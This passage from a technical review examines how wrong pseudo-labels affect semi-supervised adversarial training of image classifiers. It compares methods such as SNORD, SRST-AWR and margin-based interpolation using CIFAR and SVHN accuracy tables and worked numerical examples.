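The last result is surprising because the teacher had assigned each of half a million images to one of the ten classes, though few belonged to any of them. It agrees with the irrelevant-data theorem in that the irrelevant images dilute the useful ones but do not rule out robustness. Students trained with random noise instead of attacks were more sensitive to irrelevant images, and did worse than their baseline when 20% or fewer of the images were relevant.

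Random web images may be harmless because they look like none of the classes. A confidence filter lets through images that do resemble a class, such as a moose that looks like a deer or a horse. These lie near the boundaries the student has to learn, and a few tens of thousands of them might do more harm than half a million random images. Neither 2019 group tested this.

Work on semi-supervised training without attacks supports the distinction. In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on 40 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, then added images from other collections. FixMatch had 71.3% accuracy without the additions. Adding 50,000 images from CIFAR-100, whose classes resemble those of CIFAR-10, lowered it to 62.5%, while adding 50,000 house-number digits from SVHN lowered it only to 70.5%. FlexMatch, which sets a separate confidence threshold for each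 class, lost 14.9 points with CIFAR-100 and 9.8 with SVHN, so distant images aren't always harmless. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, but the losses from CIFAR-100 are too large to be due to chance alone.

By the end of training, CIFAR-100 images passed FixMatch's threshold only 2.2% as often as CIFAR-10 images did. SVHN digits passed slightly more often, at 2.8%, but did much less damage. The kind of image that passed seems to have mattered more than the number, unless many more passed earlier in training. Robust self-training has no such threshold and trains on every image in the pool, so its filter has to remove harmful images before training.

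### Who labels a generated image?

Many recent robust classifiers train on images from a diffusion model instead of the web. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in small steps, and it can then turn pure noise into a new image. Ghosh and colleagues report that another method by Gowal and others, separate from BYORL, reached about 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 million generated images. The best semi-supervised method that Ghosh and colleagues found on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, used a few hundred million.

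A generated image can get its label in two ways. Some generators are given a class, which can serve as the label, but that label is wrong whenever the generator produces something else. Other generators take no class, so a teacher has to label their images, as it does with web images. Ghosh and colleagues labelled a million such images using a teacher trained normally on the labelled data.

A teacher with 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images would mislabel 40,000 of every million generated images if it did equally well on them. The real rate is hard to establish because generated images come with no record of what they show. Some may show a shape halfway between a cat and a dog, which has no correct label. There seems to be no published count of wrong labels among the generated images used in adversarial training, so nobody can say how much these errors harm the robust model.

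Ghosh and colleagues report accuracies that give some indirect evidence. All the CIFAR-10 students in the table are 28-layer networks trained with TRADES. Training times are for a single data-centre graphics card and exclude the time spent generating images.

| Extra images | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Stability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 49.2% | 58% | 10.7 hours |
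| 500,000 from the web | 89.7% | 58.6% | 65% | 28.5 hours |
| A fifth of these, random | 87.1% | 54.2% | 62% | 14.3 hours |
| A fifth of these, by clustering | 88.7% | 57.8% | 65% | 14.8 hours |
| 1 million generated | 85.7% | 58.4% | 68% | 57.1 hours |
| A fifth of these, random | 85.4% | 54.2% | 63% | 14.3 hours |
| A fifth of these, by clustering | 85.5% | 57.2% | 67% | 15.3 hours |

The full web set and the full generated set led to almost the same robust accuracy, but the web images raised standard accuracy by 4.8 points, while the generated images raised it by only 0.8. Nearly all the benefit of the generated images came from higher stability.

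Wrong labels could explain this, since they mainly lower standard accuracy. Another possible explanation is that the generator learned from CIFAR-10's own images, so its output may contain little new information about the classes, however accurate the labels are. Generated images are not always worse than real ones. On SVHN, a million generated images gave 97.4% standard accuracy, compared with 97.1% for the 531,000 real extra images.

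### Choosing a fifth of the images by clustering

The best selection method of Ghosh and colleagues looks for images that lie between two groups in the teacher's internal representation.

1. Run every unlabelled image x through the teacher and record the output h(x) of the layer before the last, a list of numbers that describes the image.
2. Divide these lists into k groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that places k centres so that each list is as close as possible to its nearest centre.
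3. For each image, compute how much further away the second-nearest centre is than the nearest:

$$\Delta(x) = \|h(x) - \mu_{2}\| - \|h(x) - \mu_{1}\|$$

4. Take images with the smallest Δ, which are almost equally close to two centres, and add some images from further away.

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the nearest and second-nearest centres. A parameter β sets the share of selected images that come from near the boundary.

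On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the web images chosen this way gave 57.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.8 points less than the full set and 3.6 more than a random fifth. A tenth gave only 55.3%. On SVHN, a tenth was enough to reach 75.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 75.3% for all 531,000 extra images.

The method also helped on a small medical task with 852 labelled chest X-rays, half of them from COVID-19 patients, and a pool of unlabelled X-rays from another collection. Robust accuracy was 56% with a tenth of the pool chosen by clustering, 53% with a random tenth and 58% with the whole pool.

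Selecting images saves less computing time than the table suggests. Students trained on a fifth of the images reached their best robust accuracy after about 100 epochs, compared with about 200 for the full set of web images and 400 for the full set of generated ones. An epoch here means 50,000 images processed, whatever the size of the pool. Ghosh and colleagues also stopped training on the full sets at epoch 100. With the better of two learning-rate schedules, the full web set then gave 88.0% standard accuracy and 57.6% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the selected fifth. Most of the time saved on web images therefore came from stopping early, which needs no selection. Selection had a clearer advantage for generated images, at 57.2% against 55.9%.

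Their other method fine-tunes the diffusion model with an added penalty on Δ so that it produces more images that lie between two groups, which avoids generating many images and discarding most of them. A student trained with 200,000 of the fine-tuned model's images had 57.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The whole process took 15.7 hours, compared with 61.0 hours to generate and train on a million ordinary images. At the generator's speed of about 71 images per second, generating 100 million images would take more than 16 days.

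### Do boundary images have the worst labels?

Images near the teacher's decision boundary are probably mislabeled more often than average, but the results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this matters more for some selection rules than for others.

They also tried choosing the images the teacher was least confident about. A fifth of the web images chosen this way gave 54.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, hardly better than the 54.2% from a random fifth. They observe that this rule can select noisy outliers. In a web collection, the images a teacher is least confident about are likely to include many that belong to none of the classes, and the student then trains on an arbitrary label for each.

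Clustering did 3.3 points better, so it probably selects fewer of these images, but the formula for Δ doesn't exclude them. For example, if two centres are 10 units apart and an image lies on the line between them, 3 units from one and 7 from the other, its Δ is 4. If the image is then moved 20 units away from that line, at a right angle, it resembles neither group, but its distances become 20.2 and 21.2 and its Δ shrinks to about 1. An outlier can therefore rank as a better boundary image than a real cat that looks somewhat like a dog.

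Wrong labels could also explain the best values of β. On generated CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy peaked when 40% of the selected images came from near the boundary, and on real SVHN images it peaked at 60%. Ghosh and colleagues explain that too many boundary images cause overfitting, and that the risk grows with the amount of extra data. Wrong labels near the boundary would produce a similar peak, at a higher percentage on SVHN because teachers make fewer mistakes there. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

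On SVHN, Ghosh and colleagues report a negligible difference between training on true labels and on pseudo-labels. If their teacher was about as accurate as that of Carmon and colleagues, roughly 8,500 of the extra images had wrong labels. Even if all of these were in the selected tenth, only 16% of its labels would have been wrong. This suggests that a moderate number of boundary errors does little harm, but it doesn't establish this for a pool of web images, where the images near the boundary may also include some that no label fits.

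## Can the robust training stage be made to tolerate wrong labels?

Better teachers and cleaner image pools reduce the number of wrong labels, but some always remain when robust training begins. A researcher can then change how the student uses the labels, or rely more on training terms that don't need labels. These changes add no new information about the images. They help when the teacher was unsure of a wrong label, or when correct labels on similar images contradict it. They help little when the teacher confidently mislabels a whole group, as with the dark-room cats.

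### Soft labels and sampled labels

With soft labels, the student learns from the probability p_T that the teacher gives to each class c, and its loss on the clean image x becomes

$$-\sum_{c} p_T(c\,|\,x)\,\log p_\theta(c\,|\,x)$$

Another option is to draw one class at random from the teacher's probabilities each time the image comes up. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three photographs of cats and a teacher with three classes.

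| | Confident error | Uncertain error | Uncertain but right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities (cat, dog, deer) | 2%, 97%, 1% | 40%, 45%, 15% | 45%, 40%, 15% |
| Hard label | Always "dog" | Always "dog" | Always "cat" |
| Sampled label | "Cat" 2% of the time | "Cat" 40% of the time | "Cat" 45% of the time |

Over 200 passes through the data, sampling gives the confident error the label "cat" about four times, which changes almost nothing. The uncertain error gets the label "cat" about 80 times instead of never. But the photograph that the teacher classified correctly gets the correct label only about 90 times instead of 200.

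Sampling labels from the teacher's probabilities raises the noise rate. If those probabilities are 45%, 40% and 15% and are accurate, the top class is right 45% of the time and a sampled class only 38.5% of the time. But sampling also makes wrong labels harder for the student to memorise, as the changing flips in *NoiLin* do.

The loss on sampled labels, averaged over many draws, equals the loss on soft labels, so sampling only adds randomness to the student's updates.

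Soft labels also preserve the teacher's ranking, so a student that fits them perfectly still gives "dog" 45% and "cat" 40% for the uncertain error. But they let other images offset the error more easily. Suppose the student can't distinguish this photograph from one of another cat, to which the teacher gives 80% "cat" and 15% "dog". The average target is then 60% "cat" and 30% "dog", so the student predicts "cat", whereas hard labels would have produced a tie. If the confident error replaces the uncertain one, the average is 41% "cat" and 56% "dog", so the student predicts "dog".

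### SNORD's noise-aware rectification

SNORD, the method of Wu and colleagues that begins with a FixMatch teacher, combines soft and sampled labels in its second stage. The robust loss has the same form as in robust self-training, with the same penalty weight of 6. The target is a mixture:

$$\hat y = \lambda\, p(x) + (1-\lambda)\, y$$

Here p(x) is the teacher's distribution and y is a one-hot label, which marks the true class for a labelled image and a class sampled from p(x) for an unlabelled one. Wu and colleagues call this noise-aware rectification and set λ to 0.5.

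For the uncertain error in the table, drawing "cat" gives a target of 70%, 22.5% and 7.5%, and drawing "dog" gives 20%, 72.5% and 7.5%. If SNORD used the teacher's top class instead of sampling, the student would always train on the "dog" target, which is further from the true label than the teacher's probabilities are.

Wu and colleagues present the mixture partly as a way to sharpen the labels. Each target is sharper than p(x), but the targets for an unlabelled image average out to p(x) for any λ, so λ only controls how much they fluctuate. On labelled images, the effect of λ does not average out, because a λ of 0.5 guarantees the true class at least half the probability. The averaging on unlabelled images may help explain why results stayed about the same for λ between 0.25 and 0.5. In the same tests, sampling did better than using the top class.

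### Online distillation

Robust self-training labels the images once, but SNORD keeps training the teacher alongside the student. On CIFAR, the student starts after 128 epochs of FixMatch training, and the teacher then produces new labels after every five further epochs. At epoch t it labels a slightly shifted or flipped copy α(x) of each image:

$$p^{t}(x) = f^{\,t}_{\text{teacher}}(\alpha(x))$$

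This helps with errors that the teacher later corrects, and with images for which its predictions keep changing. If successive versions of the teacher assign "cat" probabilities of 45%, 40% and 50%, the student learns from a probability close to their average. An error that the teacher repeats at every epoch stays in the labels. As in robust self-training, the student's own mistakes never affect the labels.

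Wu and colleagues tested rectification and online distillation separately, always with a FixMatch teacher.

| Second stage | CIFAR-10, 1% of labels: standard | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, 5% of labels: standard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79.91% | 48.72% | 48.57% | 22.78% |
| Rectification | 81.81% | 49.09% | 49.84% | 23.13% |
| Online distillation | 81.55% | 48.34% | 48.52% | 23.34% |
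| Both | 80.60% | 49.47% | 48.29% | 23.42% |

Together they add 0.75 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on CIFAR-100. Replacing a standard teacher with FixMatch added 17.0 and 8.3 points, respectively. Online distillation alone slightly lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of these figures come from single runs, so they are weak evidence for ranking the components.

The small gain on CIFAR-100 is more informative. More than 40% of the pseudo-labels there were wrong, so a second stage that corrected many of them should have had plenty of room to improve standard accuracy, but standard accuracy fell slightly with both components.

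### Adversarial pretraining

Contrastive learning, which ACL and DynACL++ use for pretraining, commonly has a loss of this form:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,s(z',\,z)}}{\sum_{n} e^{\,s(z',\,z_n)}}$$

The network turns an image into a list of numbers z and its altered version into z′, and s measures how similar two lists are. The loss is small when z′ is more similar to z than to the lists zₙ of other images. Adversarial pretraining finds a perturbation that makes the loss large, then trains the network to make it small again. A shorter round of robust self-training then teaches the network to predict classes, and ACL and DynACL++ use the teacher's soft probabilities in this round.

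Wu and colleagues added rectification and online distillation to both methods, without the FixMatch teacher. They again used 1% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10: standard | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: standard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 75.5% | 46.2% | 42.6% | 21.9% |
| ACL with SNORD's second stage | 81.2% | 48.2% | 50.7% | 21.8% |
| DynACL++ | 76.8% | 47.0% | 42.8% | 21.9% |
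| DynACL++ with SNORD's second stage | 80.5% | 48.5% | 48.9% | 22.2% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2 points. On CIFAR-100, ACL gained eight points of standard accuracy, evidently because the second stage let the student learn more from the teacher's labels. Its robust accuracy did not improve, so its stability fell from 51% to 43%.

Starting the SNORD student from pretrained weights helped on CIFAR-10, where more than 85% of the pseudo-labels were right, but not on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues blame wrong labels for the difference. Their explanation is plausible, because pretraining can put similar images close together, but only labels can identify each group's class. If nearly half the labels are wrong, fine-tuning attaches wrong classes to well-formed groups and may break up the groups as it fits contradictory labels.

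The accuracies fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, pretraining left stability at 61% and raised standard accuracy by 1.6 points, which accounts for the whole 0.9-point gain in robust accuracy. Wrong labels also damage standard accuracy the most. But CIFAR-100 is a harder task as well as a noisier one, and it may need more than the 30 epochs of fine-tuning that the pretrained students had. The students that started from scratch trained for 200 epochs. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 with true labels for the same 30 epochs would show whether the noise is responsible.

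### Confidence thresholds and extra weight on true labels

The robust stage could also use a confidence threshold, as FixMatch does. A 95% threshold would keep the confident error from the three-class example and drop both uncertain photographs, including the one with the right label.

SNORD and SRST-AWR, a method described below, keep every image in the robust stage. This is useful because a threshold would drop images near the decision boundary. Ghosh and colleagues select those images on purpose because images far from the boundary are already fairly safe. A compromise would be to drop the doubtful label but keep the image in the stability penalty, which doesn't need a label.

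Giving true labels more weight limits the influence of all pseudo-labels at once. Ghosh and colleagues write the robust loss as

$$\frac{\gamma}{n_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) \;+\; \frac{1-\gamma}{n_u}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,\hat y)$$

where n_l and n_u are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled images. If the teacher mislabels a fraction e of the unlabelled images, the wrong labels have a share (1 − γ)e of the total weight. With e at 20%, this is 10% for γ = 0.5 and 4% for γ = 0.8. With 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled images, however, each labelled image then counts 11.5 or 46 times as much as an unlabelled one, so the student may memorise the labelled images. At γ = 1, the unlabelled images have no effect at all. Extra weight also can't correct the teacher on dark-room cats unless some of the labelled images show cats in dark rooms.

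### Stability terms that need no labels

Raising the weight of the TRADES penalty, which uses no labels, makes training depend less on the teacher. But it also makes the student's wrong predictions more stable under perturbation and usually lowers standard accuracy, which is already the weak point of a student with an inaccurate teacher.

A recent method puts more of the work on such terms. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, use hard labels from Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method whose teacher is a running average of the network in training. These labels appear only in the cross-entropy on clean images. The training attack looks for the perturbed image x′ that maximises

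$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big) + \beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{con}}(z',z)$$

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the prediction moves, as in TRADES. The contrastive term ℓ_con is large when the network's internal representation of the perturbed image no longer resembles those of other images in its class. The current student's predictions determine the classes.

The student's own mistakes, not the teacher's, therefore affect the attack. If the student mistakes a cat photographed in a dark room for a dog, the contrastive term groups the photograph with dogs, the attack pushes it away from them, and training pulls it back. This grouping can change later in training, unlike a fixed pseudo-label. But Zhang, Wu and Yang leave the clean-image loss unchanged, and its hard labels stay the same throughout training, so a confident teacher error still reaches the student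 in full.

### The two risk bounds behind SRST-AWR

Yang, Kong and Kim looked for a better way to weight the stability penalty. They described their method, SRST-AWR (semi-supervised robust self-training via adaptively weighted regularization), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (2023).

They start from the split of robust error into natural error and boundary error. Let F(x) be the student's top class for a clean image, z the perturbed version that changes this answer if any permitted one does, and Y the true class. Their theorems bound the robust error in two ways:

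$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} \le R_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{F(x)\ne F(z)\}\; P(Y \ne F(z)\,|\,x)\big]$$

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} \le R_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{F(x)\ne F(z)\}\; P(Y = F(x)\,|\,x)\big]$$

The factor 𝟙 is 1 if the attack changes the answer and 0 otherwise. TRADES penalises every such change. The bounds multiply 𝟙 by the probability that the change matters. One uses the probability that the new answer is wrong, and the other uses P(Y = F(x)), the probability that the old answer was right. Suppose the student calls a cat a dog and an attack changes the answer to "deer". The image was already an error, so the change does not lower robust accuracy. The bound that uses P(Y = F(x)) does not count this change, but the other bound does. The proof of the P(Y = F(x)) bound uses only equalities, so this bound is an exact formula for the robust error.

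Nobody knows these probabilities for an unlabelled image, so SRST-AWR estimates them from the teacher. Its loss has three parts:

$$\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell_{\mathrm{LS}}(x,y) + \frac{\gamma}{n_u}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta^{\tau}(x)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{n_u}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} w(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\hat x)\big)$$

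The first part is cross-entropy on the true labels, softened so that a fifth of the probability is spread evenly over all classes. The second part is the distillation term, which makes the student's probabilities on clean unlabelled images match the teacher's. The temperature τ divides the raw scores of both networks before they become probabilities. Since it applies equally to both, a student that matches perfectly ends up with the teacher's original probabilities. The last part is the TRADES penalty, with x̂ the result of a ten-step PGD attack and an adaptive weight for each image:

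$$w(x) = \beta \sum_c p_T(c|x)\,p_\theta(c|x) + (1-\beta)\Big(1 - \sum_c p_T(c|x)\,p_\theta(c|\hat x)\Big)$$

The weight is high when the student agrees with the teacher on the clean image but not on the perturbed one. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues set γ to 4, λ to 20 and β to 0.5, the value of β at which robustness was highest.

### What the adaptive weight does to a wrong label

Take a photograph of a cat again, with β at 0.5. These numbers are also invented.

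| Teacher's probabilities (cat, dog, deer) | Student, clean image | Student, perturbed image | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 2%, 1% | 80%, 15%, 5% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.69 |
| 2%, 97%, 1% | 80%, 15%, 5% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.33 |
| 2%, 97%, 1% | 15%, 80%, 5% | 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.69 |

If the teacher is wrong and the student is right, the weight is less than half what it would be with a correct teacher. This weakens the penalty on this image, even though the penalty would have protected a correct answer. If the student has learned the teacher's mistake, the weight returns to 0.69, and the penalty protects "dog" as strongly as it would have protected "cat". So the weight reduces the influence of images on which the teacher and student disagree, but it doesn't correct errors they share. In both cases, the distillation term still trains the student to predict "dog" at full strength.

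Any benefit against noise must therefore come from focusing the student's limited capacity on images with uncontested labels. The weight also helps without noise. With all CIFAR-10 labels, it raised the standard accuracy of TRADES from 83.9% to 87.0%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 51.7% to 52.0%.

### The teacher's share and the loss's share

Yang and colleagues compared SRST-AWR with robust self-training, whose teacher learned only from the labelled images. They used 4,000 labels on the CIFAR datasets and 1,000 on the others. The teacher accuracies come from the paper's appendix.

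| Data set | Standard teacher | FixMatch teacher | Robust self-training: standard | AutoAttack | SRST-AWR: standard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 95.9% | 79.8% | 46.7% | 84.6% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 64.8% | 47.4% | 14.7% | 54.3% | 25.6% |
| SVHN | 83.5% | 97.1% | 86.5% | 42.4% | 91.9% | 50.8% |
| STL-10 | 56.6% | 92.5% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 89.6% | 70.0% |

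On CIFAR-10, SRST-AWR matched the 51.7% that TRADES reached with all 50,000 labels. On STL-10 it doubled the robust accuracy of robust self-training.

The robust self-training students were more accurate than their standard teachers on three of the four data sets, much as Carmon and colleagues found in 2019. The UAT++ student on SVHN had 91.1% standard accuracy, almost eight points more than its teacher. But every SRST-AWR student was less accurate than its FixMatch teacher.

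SRST-AWR changes both the teacher and the loss, but Yang and colleagues also tested the other combinations on CIFAR-10. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack. I assume that their "RST-AWR" row refers to the new loss with a standard teacher.

| | Robust self-training loss | SRST-AWR loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard teacher | 46.7% | 49.3% |
| FixMatch teacher | 49.3% | 51.7% |

The better teacher adds about 2.5 points with either loss, and the new loss adds about 2.5 with either teacher, so each accounts for half the gain. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with hard labels lowered SRST-AWR from 51.7% to 50.0%. Soft labels therefore seem to explain 1.7 points of the new loss's gain, leaving about 0.7 for the adaptive weight, the softened true labels and a larger penalty.

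That 1.7-point gain probably has little to do with wrong labels. A teacher's mistakes mainly lower standard accuracy, which was almost the same with hard labels, at 84.4%, so soft labels helped by raising stability from 59% to 61%. The gain looks more like the reduction in robust overfitting that Dong and colleagues achieved with softened labels, which would occur even with a perfect teacher.

On STL-10, the teacher matters far more. The comparison didn't include robust self-training with a FixMatch teacher, but SRST-AWR with the weight fixed at 1 is a similar setup. It had 63.4% robust accuracy, 29 points above robust self-training. The full method had 72.5% in this test and 70.0% in the main one, both with 1,000 labels, and Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

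The weight appears to help more in their tests with few labels. With 500 CIFAR-10 labels, it raised robust accuracy from 43.9% to 50.8%. But the baseline seems low, since Wu and colleagues' simplest student, trained using TRADES and pseudo-labels from a FixMatch teacher, reached 48.7% with 450 labels. Better settings might therefore have closed much of the gap without the weight.

The comparison with robust self-training has other weaknesses. Yang and colleagues chose λ for SRST-AWR to maximise robust accuracy but kept settings from earlier studies for most of the other methods. They say in one place that they used the test set to pick the best saved version of each model, and in another that they used a validation set.

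According to the appendix, the training attack used the teacher's labels on every data set except CIFAR-10. If this was also true of robust self-training, wrong labels could affect its attack, which they cannot do in the method's original form. This may partly explain why robust self-training did worse than UAT++ on those three data sets.

### A second group's results

In *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) gave all the competing methods FixMatch pseudo-labels. They used the same data sets, label budgets and network designs as Yang and colleagues, apart from STL-10, and trained each student three times. The table gives mean accuracy under AutoAttack.

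| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 49.3% | 25.8% | 45.4% |
| Robust self-training | 50.7% | 26.2% | 49.1% |
| SRST-AWR | 51.7% | 25.1% | 45.0% |
| Margin-based interpolation | 51.2% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| Interpolation with adaptive weight | 52.0% | 25.8% | 53.2% |

With a good teacher, SRST-AWR beats robust self-training by only one point on CIFAR-10 and does worse on the other two data sets. On CIFAR-100, robust self-training did slightly better than the 25.6% that Yang and colleagues reported for SRST-AWR. Nearly all of SRST-AWR's 11-point advantage in the original comparison therefore seems to come from the teacher, and perhaps from soft labels, since Ye and colleagues define the pseudo-labels as probabilities for every method.

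Their own method changes the attack. It first finds a perturbed image with PGD, then moves back along the straight line towards the clean image until the student's mistake is no larger than a chosen margin ρ:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \alpha\,x_{\mathrm{pgd}} + (1-\alpha)\,x, \qquad \max_k s_k - \sum_c p_T(c|x)\,s_c \;\le\; \rho$$

Here s_c is the score the student gives class c on the interpolated image. A few bisection steps find the largest suitable α without running another attack.

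The method also stops wrong labels from steering large perturbations, so long as the student disagrees with those labels, a useful effect that Ye and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose the student gives a clean cat photograph 80% "cat" and 15% "dog", while the teacher is 97% sure of "dog". The left-hand side of the condition is already about 0.64 before any attack. If ρ is smaller than that, the bisection shrinks α almost to zero and the perturbation nearly disappears. If the teacher were confident and right, the left-hand side would start at 0.02, leaving room for a larger perturbation. However, the method also weakens the attack on images where the teacher is right but unsure.

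The gains over robust self-training are 0.2 to 0.7 points, and part of that comes from a schedule that temporarily raises the perturbation limit to 10/255. On CIFAR-10, interpolation alone added 0.2 points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

### ARMOURED and the choice of attack

Remedies that change the attack or the penalty need especially careful testing, because they may protect the model against only one attack. ARMOURED (2021) is a clear example. It trains an ensemble of networks, uses them to select reliable pseudo-labels, and rewards them for differing from one another. Yang and colleagues compared its published results with those of SRST-AWR on a smaller network of matching design. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN.

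| Method and data set | PGD, 7 steps | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOURED, CIFAR-10 | 55.1% | 35.2% | 19.9 points |
| SRST-AWR, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 47.4% | 5.0 points |
| ARMOURED, SVHN | 62.1% | 23.4% | 38.8 points |
| SRST-AWR, SVHN | 81.2% | 78.2% | 3.0 points |

ARMOURED looks like the more robust method on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but it is 12 points worse under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give PGD little useful direction. Testing ARMOURED only with PGD could therefore make selecting pseudo-labels by ensemble seem more effective than it is.

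SRST-AWR can have this problem too. When Ye and colleagues trained it on SVHN, both it and robust self-training had 59.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, it was four points less accurate than robust self-training, and results varied by about four points between runs.
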